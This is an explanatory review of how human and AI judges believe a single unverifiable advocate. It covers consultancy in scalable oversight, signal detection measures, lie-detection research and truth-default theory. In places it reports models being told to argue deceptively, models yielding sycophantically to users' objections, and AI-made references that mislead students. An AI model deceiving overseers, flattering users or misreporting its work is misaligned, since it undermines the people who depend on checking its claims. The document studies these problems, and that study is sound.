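# Default credulity in human and model judges facing a single advocate

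## The lone advocate, the judge and how credulity is measured

Default credulity is the tendency to accept what a speaker says when there is no way to check it. Suppose a reviewer who has not read a long document has to decide which of two answers to a question about it is right. Before deciding, the reviewer may question one expert who has read the document for a while and read the passages the expert chooses to quote. If the reviewer simply goes along with the expert, the verdict is right only when the expert's answer is right.

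The reviewer here is the judge, who must accept or reject a claim without being able to check it fully. The expert is a lone advocate, the only party that argues before the judge. The judge does not know whether the advocate is right or whether the advocate is honest. A person or a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) can fill either role.

Researchers who study how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger AI system call the single-advocate arrangement consultancy. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a baseline for debate, in which two experts argue for opposing answers before the same judge. Experts in a debate have a reason to expose each other's false statements, but in a consultancy the judge has to find them, despite being less equipped to do so than an expert.

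Consultancy has two versions, and a credulous judge scores very differently in them. In assigned consultancy, the experimenter sets the answer that the expert must argue for, usually the wrong one half the time. In open consultancy, the expert argues for the answer it would itself choose. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) studied both in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, with language models in every role. A judge who believed everything would score 50% in their assigned version. In their open version, that judge would match the expert model's accuracy, which was 88% on questions about a text that only the expert could see, 84% on questions without such a text and 71% on questions involving images. The scores differ because the two versions have different base rates, meaning the share of messages that are honest or correct.

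There is some dispute over which version is the better test. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) argues for open consultancy, because an expert forced to defend an answer it would not endorse may argue badly, which makes the assigned version artificially weak. But the assigned version has the practical advantage of producing as many wrong claims as right ones, and credulity does harm when the claim is wrong. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confirmation bias* that "open consultancy" has two meanings. It originally meant that developers also train the expert on the judge's verdicts, so that it learns to convince. Most experiments, including theirs and those of Kenton and colleagues, skip this training, so the judge faces a less practised persuader.

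### Why human feedback resembles consultancy

Developers train many language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those scores, and developers then train the first model to produce outputs with high predicted scores. If people cannot tell true outputs from false ones, the training rewards outputs for sounding true. Michael and colleagues designed assigned consultancy as a worst-case version of this process, in which a non-expert again faces a single expert whose claims are unreliable.

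They also list differences between consultancy and RLHF. The consultant is explicitly told to deceive whenever it has the wrong answer, whereas in RLHF any dishonesty would be a by-product of the scoring. A model in training may also be right far more than half the time, which makes open consultancy the closer match on that point. RLHF that uses rankings differs slightly more, because the rater sees two outputs side by side, although neither rebuts the other.

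The resemblance extends beyond training to ordinary use. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) observe in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in a consultancy. On that view, anyone who asks a chatbot something they could not work out themselves is a judge facing a lone advocate, usually in an open consultancy.

### Lies, mistakes and selective truths

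A lone advocate can leave a judge with a false belief in several ways. Suppose the document is an accident inquiry, the reviewer must decide whether the driver or the brakes were at fault, and the correct answer is the brakes. An expert who knows this and tells the reviewer that the inquiry cleared the brakes is lying. An expert who says the same thing after misreading a table has made an honest error. Another expert might mislead the reviewer with only true statements, by quoting word for word the page on which the driver admits to being tired and leaving out the page on the brakes.

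Different safeguards work against each of these. Signs of deceit, if there are any, will not reveal that an expert is sincerely mistaken. Checking quotations catches invented ones but not omissions. In the experiments of Michael and colleagues, software marked quotations as verbatim, so the judges could trust every quoted word. They still found consultancies considerably harder than debates, because they could not tell whether the expert was lying outright or hiding the passages that mattered.

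The distinction also affects what a study counts. Lie-detection research classifies statements by whether the speaker was honest, while consultancy research classifies them by whether the answer was correct. A sincere but mistaken expert therefore counts as honest in the first and incorrect in the second. Researchers can compute a false acceptance rate (the share of false claims that the judge accepts) in either field, but the two rates are not interchangeable.

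### Truth bias, truth default and sycophancy

Levine's *Deception and Deception Detection*, a summary of three decades of research on lying, measures truth bias as the number of messages judged honest divided by the total number judged. The same ratio can be used for claims judged correct. The rate indicates truth bias only if it exceeds the base rate, which is the share of messages that are actually honest. A judge who calls 90% of messages honest is not biased if 90% of them are, though the judge may still be wrong about which ones. The opposite tendency, judging too many messages false, is called lie bias.

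*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (Jittham, 2026) reports both excess belief and excess doubt in one experiment. Six language models, all since superseded, read 200 hotel reviews and judged whether each reviewer had stayed at the hotel. Half had, so a model that called more than 50% of the reviews genuine showed excess belief. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 recognised 98% of the genuine reviews but only 14% of the fakes. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was too doubtful, calling only 30.5% of all the reviews genuine.

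Truth default, the central idea of Levine's truth-default theory, is a state of mind in which the question of whether a message is honest does not come up. A trigger is an event that ends this state and makes the judge start to doubt. A judge who weighs every message and accepts most of them, believing that most speakers are honest, has a high acceptance rate but is not in the default state. A standard experiment cannot observe the state directly, because asking "is this person lying?" raises the question. High truth bias in such an experiment is therefore at best indirect evidence of a truth default outside it. For language models, the acceptance rate is as easy to compute as it is for people, but it is not clear what the state would consist of.

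Sycophancy is agreeing with the user, the person who asks for the verdict, to please them. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) describes it as a known side effect of RLHF. It differs from truth bias, which is a tendency to believe the message being judged. If a user says that a genuine-looking review is surely fake, a credulous judge accepts the review and a sycophantic one rejects it. When the user is also the advocate, both tendencies push the judge towards acceptance, so a single verdict is not enough to tell them apart.

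Jittham separated readiness to yield to the user from readiness to believe the review by having the user assert the opposite of the model's verdict after it was given, whatever it was. The models abandoned a correct verdict in 13% to 27.5% of trials, which is a reasonable measure of sycophancy. Jittham's main index, the rise in truth bias after the user's objection, is a less clean measure because it mixes the two.

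Another related concept is automation bias, which Recchia and colleagues describe as people's tendency to assume that a machine's solution is correct and to neglect contrary information. It may be one cause of a high truth bias when the advocate is a machine.

### Separating discernment from readiness to accept

A judge can accept many false claims because true and false claims look alike to it, or because it accepts nearly everything, including claims that look weak. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied in studies of perception, measures these two causes separately. In the standard account, set out in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999), each claim gives the judge an impression of how well supported it is. True claims seem better supported on average, but some false claims seem better supported than some true ones. The judge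 sets a threshold and accepts every claim whose impression is above it.

Let H be the share of true claims that the judge accepts and F the share of false claims that it accepts, so F is the false acceptance rate. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into the point on the standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Discriminability, d′, is the distance between the average impression of a true claim and that of a false one, and a d′ of 0 means the judge cannot tell them apart. The criterion, c, is the position of the line, or how much support the judge demands. When c is 0 the judge favours neither verdict, and a negative c means the judge leans towards accepting.

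Suppose a judge accepts 80% of true claims and 60% of false ones. After a warning that the advocate may be dishonest, the judge accepts 60% of true claims and 40% of false ones. In the last row of the table, the judge instead gets some real help and still accepts 80% of true claims, but only 40% of false ones.

| Judge | True claims accepted (H) | False claims accepted (F) | Accuracy, half the claims true | d′ | c |
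|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 80% | 60% | 60% | 0.59 | −0.55 |
| After the warning | 60% | 40% | 60% | 0.51 | 0 |
| With real help instead | 80% | 40% | 70% | 1.09 | −0.29 |

Accuracy is 60% before and after the warning. On a balanced set it equals 0.5 + (H − F)/2, as notes on detection procedures from the University of Birmingham put it, so only the gap between the two rates matters and the warning left the gap at 20 points. A reader who saw only the accuracy would conclude that nothing had happened. In fact the judge now turns away a third of the false claims it used to accept, and a quarter of the true ones. (The small drop in d′ means little. With a hundred claims of each kind, the sampling error on each d′ is about 0.2.)

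Before the warning, the judge is right about 80% of true claims and 40% of false ones. Levine calls this higher accuracy on truths than on lies the veracity effect. He cautions that averaging over it is misleading, because overall accuracy then depends on the base rate, the share of claims that are true. If 90% of claims are true, the judge scores 76% before the warning and 60% after it, so the warning looks harmful. If 10% are true, the judge scores 44% before and 60% after, so the warning looks helpful.

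The same pattern appears in real data. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, had 14 models judge answers to questions about images, with and without a plausible explanation attached. With the explanations, the judges' rejection rate for wrong answers fell by 12.5 to 13.8 percentage points. Accuracy fell by less than two points, because the judges also accepted more right answers. The criterion moved about 0.4 towards acceptance, with no clear change in average d′.

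Accuracy can rank judges in the wrong order. In Jittham's hotel experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more accurate than GPT-4.1, at 60.5% against 56%, but the acceptance rates imply a d′ of about 0.61 for Claude and 0.97 for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 was less accurate because its criterion was extreme, at about −1.57. The d′ comparison is fragile because z rises steeply near 100%. If GPT-4.1 had accepted 96 of the 100 genuine reviews instead of 98, its d′ would drop to about 0.67.

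The measures have other weak points. Stanislaw and Todorov note that d′ is independent of the judge's readiness to accept only if both sets of impressions follow bell curves of equal width, and accept-or-reject verdicts alone cannot show whether they do. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), who studied when models decide to act, argue in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* that values of the criterion, c, from different benchmarks are not comparable, because c depends on each benchmark's mix of examples. It also reflects habits unrelated to belief. When the researchers reworded their questions so that "No" meant "act", the apparent caution of four of the 16 models turned out to be mostly a bias toward the word "No". The two acceptance rates are therefore worth having alongside d′ and c.

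Some researchers count rejection as the "yes" response, which reverses the sign of c. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) does this in a study of the opposite failure, excessive suspicion. It gave model overseers recommendations with increasingly detailed accounts of how an assistant had checked them. As the detail increased, the most susceptible overseer went from wrongly rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to 96%. Detection of planted errors across all five overseers was above 99% from the start, so extra suspicion could barely improve it.

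Blanket distrust shifts the criterion, c, towards rejection without improving discriminability, d′. Because it lowers false acceptance, it can be mistaken for a cure. A remedy should therefore lower false acceptance by raising d′, not only by moving c. In the table, the judge with real help meets this test, but the warned judge does not. Instructions alone may often fail it too. Stanislaw and Todorov cite research on juries in which the definition of reasonable doubt changed jurors' willingness to convict but not their ability to tell guilty defendants from innocent ones.

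Zhang and colleagues build a similar demand into their theory of how a person might check a model's claims. A review must keep the chance of accepting a false claim below one limit and the chance of accepting a true claim above another. Each additional check makes accepting a false claim less likely, but it also gives a true claim one more chance to fail. A stricter criterion can still be worthwhile where accepting a false claim would be disastrous, but it rejects more true claims, and a judge could have made the same tradeoff at any time just by accepting fewer claims.

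## Lie-detection experiments with people

Psychologists have mostly studied credulity by studying lies. *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) describes the standard experiment. Some participants, usually college students, make statements that are true or deliberately false, perhaps about their own attitudes or an event they saw. Other participants watch recordings and decide whether each speaker is lying. The judge normally knows nothing about the speaker, has no training or equipment, and sees as many lies as truths, so guessing would score 50%. As in a consultancy, the judge hears one side and cannot check it.

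### Accuracy close to chance

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled the results of 206 published and unpublished reports, the earliest from 1941. In total, 24,483 judges assessed 6,651 statements by 4,435 speakers. In a typical study, 41 judges each saw 16 people speak for just under a minute. The judges were right 54% of the time on average. The best group of judges averaged 73% and the worst 31%, but the extreme results came mostly from studies with few judgements, where chance has more effect.

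Bond and DePaulo could calculate accuracy separately for truths and lies in 207 groups of judges. These judges correctly judged 61.3% of the truths and 47.6% of the lies, so they believed just over half of the lies. Those rates imply a discriminability (d′) of about 0.23 and a criterion (c) of about −0.17. (The rounder figures in the paper's abstract, 61% and 47%, give 0.20 and −0.18.) Bond and DePaulo also calculated d′ for each group and got an average of 0.24.

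So judges' bias towards belief is mild, and their ability to tell lies from truths is very poor. The poor ability accounts for nearly all of their inaccuracy. Bond and DePaulo calculated that judges with a d′ of 0.24 and no bias would score 54.8%, while the real judges scored 54.5%. Removing the bias would have changed which mistakes they made but hardly reduced the number, at least where half the statements are lies.

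Studies differ much more in how trusting their judges are than in how discerning they are. Where judges caught more lies, they also tended to recognise fewer truths (the correlation was −0.53), which is what one would expect if some groups were simply more suspicious than others. Bond and DePaulo's averages for different kinds of study show the same thing:

| Setting | Judged honest | Judged correctly |
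|---|---|---|
| Video without sound | 52.2% | 50.5% |
| Sound only | 58.8% | 53.0% |
| Video with sound | 56.3% | 54.0% |
| Judge talks with the speaker | 65.3% | 52.3% |
| Judge watches the speaker talk with someone else | 55.5% | 54.1% |
| Speaker has no special reason to want belief | 57.2% | 53.4% |
| Speaker has a special reason to want belief | 53.4% | 53.9% |
| Lay judge | 55.7% | 53.3% |
| Professional judge, such as a police officer | 52.3% | 54.5% |

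The table compares studies that may differ in other ways, so small gaps mean little. But some studies compared two settings directly. In these, people who talked with a speaker believed that speaker more than onlookers did, without being clearly better at telling lies from truths. Judges also did worse when speakers had time to prepare, and prepared statements seemed more honest. These results matter for consultancy because the expert has usually prepared and the judge usually gets to talk with the expert.

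Most consultancies run on text, so results from transcripts are also relevant. Judges who read transcripts told lies from truths better than judges who watched silent video, and about as well as judges who could hear the speaker, so any usable signal seems to be mostly in the words. Judges were also less inclined to believe a transcript than a recording with picture and sound.

People may be bad at detecting lies because they rely on the wrong signs or because there are few good signs to rely on. Hartwig and Bond tested both explanations. People do have strong ideas about what a liar is like. For instance, they associate lying with seeming incompetent (a correlation of 0.59). But Street (2015), in *ALIED*, interprets the same analyses as showing that judges mostly use the better signs available, whatever they claim to look for. If that is right, better instructions about body language would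 not help much, because liars give away too little.

### The veracity effect

Reviewers noticed long before 2006 that judges identify truths more accurately than lies. Bond and DePaulo cite a 1981 review of 15 studies in which the gap was large, and a 2000 review in which judges were right about 67% of truths and 44% of lies. Still, most researchers kept reporting a single accuracy figure for truths and lies together.

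In a 1999 article, Timothy Levine, Hee Sun Park and Steven McCornack reported as their main finding that people judge truths more accurately than lies, and named this gap the veracity effect. Levine credits the idea to Park, who had it as a master's student at the University of Hawaii. If judges believe most of what they hear, their overall accuracy should rise with the share of honest messages, and the experiments found that it did.

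The effect also explained an older finding by Levine and McCornack, who reported in 1990 that making people suspicious reduced truth bias but did not improve accuracy much. When they looked at truths and lies separately, they saw that suspicious judges catch more lies but also wrongly doubt more truths, and the two changes roughly cancel.

*A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines Bond and DePaulo's data from the standpoint of truth-default theory, focusing on the even split between truths and lies. Of the 384 groups of judges in the original analysis, 343 saw equal numbers of each. The well-known figure of 54% accuracy therefore describes settings where half the statements are lies. Bond and DePaulo had already estimated that the same judges would score roughly 60% where almost nobody lies and 48%, which is below chance, where almost everybody does.

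### Why people lean towards belief

The strictest explanation comes from the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, who argued in the early 1990s that understanding a claim already involves believing it, and that rejecting it is a separate, later step that takes effort. Psychologists call this the Spinozan account, after the philosopher Baruch Spinoza. It predicts that people who are distracted or rushed will keep believing claims they would otherwise have rejected, and that no warning can stop the initial belief from forming.

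Street reviews several later experiments that count against this account, in which people rejected statements as quickly and easily as they accepted them. In one, people who had been made suspicious also had to do a distracting second task. On Gilbert's account, the distraction should have made them more likely to believe the statements. Instead, they called slightly more statements lies than before, though the difference was small enough to be chance. Street has taken a side in this dispute, and the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum still defends Gilbert's view.

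Nadarevic and Erdfelder, whose 2013 work Street cites, suggest that the evidence for Gilbert's theory comes from situations in which people have no background knowledge and the statements tell them little. This seriously limits it as a theory of how minds work in general. The criticism offers less reassurance about a judge who has never seen the document an expert is describing, because that judge is in much the same situation.

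Levine's *Truth-Default Theory* (2014) holds that people believe others by default but can leave that state. It describes two thresholds, one for becoming suspicious and a higher one for concluding that a message is a lie. A fairly weak trigger, such as an obvious motive to lie, can cross the first, but crossing the second takes stronger evidence. Suspicion does not last indefinitely, so a listener who finds no such evidence may return to believing. Levine thinks this works well on the whole, because most people are honest most of the time and a listener who questioned everything could hardly hold a conversation.

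The theory predicts that outside the laboratory people will rarely think about honesty at all. David Clare tested this by having people watch interviews or talk face to face, with true and false content that was sometimes implausible. Before anyone had mentioned lying, some participants had to list their thoughts, and fewer than 5% mentioned honesty or deception. This is the best evidence that the default state exists, because participants weren't prompted to think about honesty. But it depends on people noticing and writing down their doubts, and they could easily leave out a passing one.

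Levine also suggests why accuracy stays so close to 50% even when people are looking for lies. Some people, he proposes, come across as honest and others do not, largely regardless of whether they are telling the truth. On this account, a few very bad liars raise the average slightly above chance.

Bond and DePaulo offer their own explanation, which they call a double standard. People find their own lies easy to excuse but imagine other liars as anxious and ashamed. Most liars are neither, so they go undetected. Judges also hesitate to call a statement a lie because that amounts to calling the speaker a liar, a serious accusation. The double standard fits the finding that people especially trust someone they are talking to. It also fits the lower credibility of speakers who badly want to be believed, since nervous people look like the imagined liar whether or not they are lying. Bond and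 DePaulo say their analysis did not test this explanation.

Street's Adaptive Lie Detector account explains truth bias without assuming that people believe statements by default. When people have good information about a particular statement, such as a confession or a telling detail, they use it. When that information is poor, which is most of the time, they rely on what they know about statements in general, such as "salespeople often lie to me". Most people have learned that most statements are honest, so they usually guess "true", which on this account is a reasonable bet.

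This account predicts that the lean will reverse where people expect lies. Police officers, who report expecting most people to lie to them, tend to show a lie bias. The account also predicts that the lean will shrink if people do not have to guess, and Street and Daniel Richardson found that it did when judges could answer "unsure". Street objects that truth-default theory has an open-ended list of triggers. If anything that makes a person say "lie" counts as a trigger, it is hard to see what result could count against the theory.

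### Street's cue-learning experiment

Street, Bischof and colleagues (2015), in *Inferring Others' Hidden Thoughts*, tested whether people rely on general expectations when the evidence about a particular speaker is weak. They invented the evidence so that they could control exactly how good it was.

Researchers told 80 participants about a fictitious earlier study in which more than 450 people had played a trivia game with a chance to cheat. All the players had supposedly denied cheating afterwards, so the cheats among them were lying. The study's researchers had supposedly coded each player's interview for four behaviours: a higher-pitched voice, an expressive face, pauses in mid-sentence and frequent use of words like "I" and "me". For each player, participants received only the name of a behaviour that the player had supposedly shown.

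In the training phase, participants learned how well each behaviour indicated honesty or lying. For each participant, the experimenters gave the four behaviours different values between 20% and 80%, where the value was the share of players showing that behaviour who were telling the truth. A behaviour at 20% was a good sign of lying, one at 80% was a good sign of honesty, and one at 50% was useless. Participants judged 40 players for each behaviour and learned after each verdict whether they were right, while a bar chart showed the running totals.

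The experimenters then told half of the participants that the game had been hard, so most players who claimed to have done well must have cheated and lied about it. They told the other half that it had been easy, so most denials of cheating were true. All the participants then judged 80 new players without feedback.

Participants called more players honest when the behaviour was a better sign of honesty. Those who thought the game was easy also called more players honest overall than those who thought it was hard (57% against 41%). This background story mattered most when the behaviour was useless as a clue, with the easy-game group calling 67% of players honest and the hard-game group only 41%. The gap narrowed as the behaviour became a better sign of either honesty or lying.

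Street and colleagues compared two ways in which people might have done this. In one model, they combine both pieces of information using Bayes' rule:

P = vk / [vk + (1 − v)(1 − k)]

Here P is the predicted share of "honest" verdicts, v is the value of the behaviour, and k is how honest the participant thinks players are in general. The best fit for k was about 60% in the easy-game group and 40% in the hard-game group. When the behaviour is useless (v = 50%), the formula predicts that the two groups will call 60% and 40% of players honest. When it is a strong sign of honesty (v = 80%), the formula predicts 86% and 73%, so the gap falls from 20 points to 13.

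In the other model, people use whichever piece of information is stronger and ignore the other. The Bayesian model fit the group averages better, with a typical error of 6.8 percentage points against 9.4, but the two models fit individual participants equally well. The researchers cautiously prefer the Bayesian model. If they are right, the narrowing gap does not show that people pay less attention to the background story when they have better evidence, because k has the same weight in the formula at every value of v and the gap still narrows.

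The results favour the Adaptive Lie Detector account over any theory in which people always lean towards belief. Given only a few sentences of background, the hard-game group leaned towards disbelief. But the experiment is a weaker test of Gilbert's and Levine's theories than it might seem. Gilbert's account is about what happens when people understand a claim, and here the only claim was the same denial every time. Levine could reply that telling people most players lied is the kind of trigger that ends the truth default.

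The study lacked the most useful comparison, a third group who heard nothing about how hard the game was. Street and colleagues acknowledge this, and expect that such a group would have leaned towards belief because people are usually honest in daily life. Truth-default theory would predict the same, for a different reason.

People's expectations about cheating may not fully explain their verdicts. The easy-game group estimated that 44.5% of players had cheated, which implies that about 55% were honest, yet it judged 67% honest when the behaviour gave no useful clues. The hard-game group's verdicts matched its own estimate almost exactly. The gap in the easy-game group might reflect a small pull towards belief beyond what people expected, or people might just round a slight majority up when they have to choose.

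### Objections to the experiments

Critics have long complained that experiments in which students tell trivial lies reveal little about lies that matter. Bond and DePaulo reply that researchers have also studied murderers' lies, lies to romantic partners and lies told in criminal interrogations, and that accuracy rarely moves far from 50%. When experimenters gave speakers a reason to care about being believed, judges got slightly better at telling lies from truths (by 0.17 standard deviations), but a comparison across all studies showed no such improvement. Higher stakes might help judges a little, but they do not seem to make them good lie detectors.

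A related objection is that real listeners can talk back, whereas most judges in these experiments watch a recording. In the studies that allowed interaction, talking to the speaker mainly made judges more trusting. This only partly answers the objection, because an ordinary conversation is not an interrogation, and skilled questioning might still work. A more serious problem is that judges had to decide on the spot, with no chance to look for evidence. Bond and DePaulo point out that people outside the laboratory usually discover lies later and by other means.

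Telling judges to look for lies may also distort the figures, because it would end any truth default. If the default is real, people in ordinary life believe more than the 57% of statements that judges called honest, and Bond and DePaulo agree that this figure may be too low. But the same procedure can also raise the figure. Judges who have no idea must still pick an answer, and Street's results with the "unsure" option suggest that many of them guess "honest". It is unclear which effect is larger, so the laboratory figure is a poor guide to how often people believe each other in general.

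Dan Sperber, Hugo Mercier and others reject the idea that listeners are gullible. They argue that people have evolved "epistemic vigilance", a set of abilities for guarding against being misled, partly because communication would break down if listeners could not generally rely on what they hear. In Street and colleagues' description of the theory, people protect themselves partly by judging the speaker, for instance by how benevolent the speaker seems. Street and colleagues largely agree, but they doubt that this requires a specialised mental mechanism, and they expect people to set such impressions aside when they have strong evidence about the statement itself.

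The lie-detection data fit the view that people are vigilant better than one might expect. Judges rejected nearly half of the lies and almost 40% of the truths, so they did not believe everything, but they were often suspicious of the wrong statements. To be vigilant effectively, people need information such as knowledge of the subject, the speaker's record or the speaker's motives, and the standard experiment withholds nearly all of it. When experimenters supply it, people can do very well. Street describes work by Charles Bond and colleagues from 2013 in which judges who knew what incentive a speaker had were almost always right. Accuracy fell to just under 80% when the judges could also consider the speaker's behaviour, although the incentive alone would have given them the answer.

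### From liars to expert advocates

The people in these experiments were mostly talking about their own feelings or experiences. When someone lies about liking a film, only they know the truth, so the judge has little to examine except the manner and detail of the report. When an expert argues about a document, the judge can check the claims against each other, the quoted passages and what the judge already knows. A judge of argument could therefore be much more discerning than a d′ of 0.23 suggests, so that figure should not be applied to consultancy.

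In other respects, a judge listening to an expert is worse off than a judge in a lie-detection experiment. Signs of deceit don't help the judge spot an honest misreading, and motive is less useful too. In Charles Bond's experiment, the incentive revealed who was lying, but a consultant who is assigned an answer wants to win the argument whether that answer is right or wrong.

The warning against mistaking trust for discernment does carry over to judges facing a single advocate. Judges in these studies varied a good deal in how much they believed but very little in how well they could tell truth from falsehood, and talking with the speaker made them more trusting but no more accurate. They also relied on their expectations when the evidence was weak. This should carry over too, though nobody in these experiments was judging expert argument. If it does, a judge who knows that the expert is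 wrong half the time should lean only slightly towards belief, if at all. A judge who has found the same expert right nine times before should lean heavily towards belief on the tenth, and will be most easily misled on questions where the judge has the least other evidence.

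## Surveys and records of how often lies occur and how they are discovered

When judges have little evidence about a particular message, they rely on how honest they expect people to be. Whether that expectation is reasonable depends on how often people lie in ordinary life. Lie-detection experiments cannot measure this frequency, because the experimenter decides how many messages are lies.

### How often people say they lie

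For years, the usual estimate was that people lie once or twice a day. It came mainly from a 1996 diary study by DePaulo and colleagues, in which 77 students recorded an average of 1.96 lies a day and 70 people from the local community recorded 0.97. In *The Prevalence of Lying in America*, Serota, Levine and Boster (2010) asked a much larger group how often they lied.

The main survey was part of an online questionnaire for American adults that also covered packaged meals, cat litter and water softeners. It defined a lie as any intentional attempt to mislead, even by leaving a few essential details out of an otherwise true account. Respondents counted the lies they had told in the past 24 hours to family, friends, business contacts, acquaintances and strangers.

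The 998 respondents reported an average of 1.65 lies each, but about 60% reported none. Half of the lies came from 5.3% of respondents, who averaged nearly 16 each, and one person reported 53. The other respondents averaged about 0.9. Serota and colleagues found the same skew in a student sample and when they reanalysed earlier data. In 2023, Serota, Levine and others reported it again in seven studies from five continents.

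People may misreport how often they lie, either by lying about it or by forgetting. Serota and Levine (2014) cite later work in which self-reported lying correlated with other measures of lying, which gives some support to self-reports of who lies more but less to the exact totals. A survey of a single day also can't separate habitual liars from ordinary people who lied unusually often that day.

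The surveys count lies per day, but a judge needs the base rate, which is the share of statements that are lies. Serota and colleagues did not ask how many conversations people had, so their figures do not provide that rate. However, people say a great many things in a day, and the average of 1.65 lies is probably a small fraction of them.

If 98% of statements were honest, judges who performed like those in Bond and DePaulo's analysis would doubt about 40 honest statements for every lie they caught. They would be right far more often if they believed every statement.

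So believing other people is a sensible default under some conditions. *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, a commentary on experiments by Stel and colleagues from the perspective of truth-default theory, recommends trust where honesty predominates and being fooled does little harm. Because lying is concentrated among a few prolific liars, someone who trusts everyone equally will seldom be misled by most speakers but will be wrong much more often about those few.

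### What makes people suspicious

If belief is the default, doubts about honesty should be rare until something prompts them. *Outcome Relevant Involvement as a Motivation for Spontaneous Veracity Judgment* (Clare, 2014) reports two thought-listing experiments. People who watched recorded interviews mentioned honesty for 4.23% of the answers if nobody had asked them about lying, and for 23.93% if they had already judged the speaker's honesty. Among people who interviewed someone face to face, the figures were under 1% and 8.46%. Clare and Levine's *Documenting the Truth-Default* (2019) also covers how seldom people assess honesty unprompted.

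Clare then tested whether people think about honesty more when the outcome matters to them, by having 186 students watch a job interview. Some believed the job had no bearing on their lives, and others believed that the person chosen could affect them. The higher stakes made no clear difference, with an average of 0.81 thoughts about honesty against 0.72. Telling students to watch for deception raised the average from 0.57 to 1.17.

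The test of stakes was fairly weak. Students in the high-stakes group rated the outcome's personal importance only slightly above the middle of the scale, and people generally know that job applicants have a reason to exaggerate. Still, an overseer probably should not count on becoming suspicious just because the verdict matters.

Truth-default theory names five triggers that can prompt suspicion:

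- a visible motive to lie
- behaviour that seems dishonest
- an account that contradicts itself
- a conflict with known facts
- a warning from a third party

Researchers do not regard the list as complete. Suspicion does not necessarily lead to disbelief. Levine recalls that in his first experiment even the people he had made most suspicious still leaned towards belief.

A trigger can also fail to appear when it is most needed. In *How Perceptions of Caller Honesty Vary During Vishing Attacks*, Armstrong, Jones and Namin gave 24 people written versions of eight scam phone calls, based on real calls that had succeeded. The readers rated the caller's honesty from 1 to 6 as each call went on. The average rating started above 5. In calls that led up to a request for something sensitive, such as a PIN, it had fallen to 2.44 by the time the caller asked, and most of the fall came before the request.

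When the request seemed innocuous, the readers' ratings of the caller's honesty stayed around 5, even though all eight callers were lying and the researchers had warned the readers that some speakers might be. In one of these calls, the scammer persuaded a support worker to visit a website that let the scammer into the company's network, and the readers rated the caller's honesty at 5.69 at that moment. The readers seem to have reacted to how alarming a call sounded, which was a poor guide to whether the caller was lying. However, there were only four calls of each kind, so the scripts could have differed in other ways that mattered.

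### How people find out about lies

In 2002, Park, Levine and colleagues asked college students to recall a lie they had discovered and explain how they had found out. Only 2.4% cited the liar's words or manner alone. Most (62%) relied on other evidence, such as information from someone else, physical evidence, a confession or a conflict with what they already knew.

Novotny, Carr, Frank and colleagues (2017), in *How People Really Suspect and Discover Lies*, thought that the word "discover" had shaped this result, because it implies proof. They asked some students how they had discovered a lie and others how they had come to suspect one. In the discovery group, 37.3% cited physical evidence, 36% cited a third party and 1.3% cited the liar's behaviour. In the suspicion group, 43.4% cited behaviour. A second study found a smaller difference in the same direction. They conclude that a liar's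 behaviour often prompts people to look for other evidence, which then confirms the lie.

That is plausible, but the students who remembered a suspicion did not have to show that it was correct. The 43.4% therefore reflects what makes people suspicious, whether or not they are right. People in lie-detection experiments are bad at telling liars from honest speakers, so many of these suspicions may have been unfounded.

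A more basic limit of all these recall studies is that nobody can remember discovering a lie they still believe. The studies therefore cannot show what share of lies people catch, or how likely any kind of evidence is to expose one. If physical evidence exposed one lie in twenty and nothing else exposed any, every student would cite physical evidence, even though 95% of lies had succeeded. The studies will over-represent lies that leave traces, and will hardly include lies about a document that the listener never reads.

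The studies indicate that when people discover a lie, they usually do so through sources other than the speaker's manner. A judge who has only the advocate's account lacks most of those sources.

### Which triggers remain with a fluent expert

In the earlier example, a reviewer must decide whether the driver or the brakes were at fault for an accident, but cannot read the inquiry. A dishonest expert says that the inquiry cleared the brakes. Nothing the reviewer knows contradicts this, so the reviewer could only notice a conflict with known facts in side details, such as a mistake about basic mechanics.

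Odd behaviour is not much help in detecting written lies either, because the reader has no face or voice to observe and a fluent expert writes as smoothly about a false claim as about a true one. Levine's *Automated Trust* (2026) applies truth-default theory to AI and begins with students who used references that AI had made up. An invented reference can look exactly like a real one, so a student who doesn't try to find the source may have no reason to doubt it.

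The reviewer may well see a motive, especially after learning that someone assigned the expert an answer to defend. But the motive is the same for right and wrong answers, so it can justify general caution without showing which claims are false. A well-made argument may also overcome that caution. In *How Information on a Motive to Lie Influences CBCA-Based Ratings*, a study of statements about sexual harassment, people who learned of a motive to lie were generally less inclined to believe the statement, but they tended to believe it anyway when it was of high quality.

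The reviewer can still check for incoherence by comparing the expert's claims with each other and with the quoted passages. This works best against an expert who has to invent a lot, and badly against one who quotes the driver's admission of tiredness but leaves out the page on the brakes, since true statements do not contradict each other. An honest expert who misread a table can also be consistent.

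A warning from a third party who had read the inquiry could get around all these problems, but with no other party before the judge, someone would have to arrange for it. A standing notice that the expert may be wrong applies equally to true and false claims. In practice, the judge has only inconsistencies that a skilled expert can avoid, a motive that doesn't distinguish true claims from false ones, and a warning that may not be given.

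### How often deployed models misreport

The case for believing people depends on their mostly being honest. Making the same case for AI advocates would require knowing how often, in ordinary use, they misstate what they did or what they know. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a model released in September, contains one of the closest published measurements.

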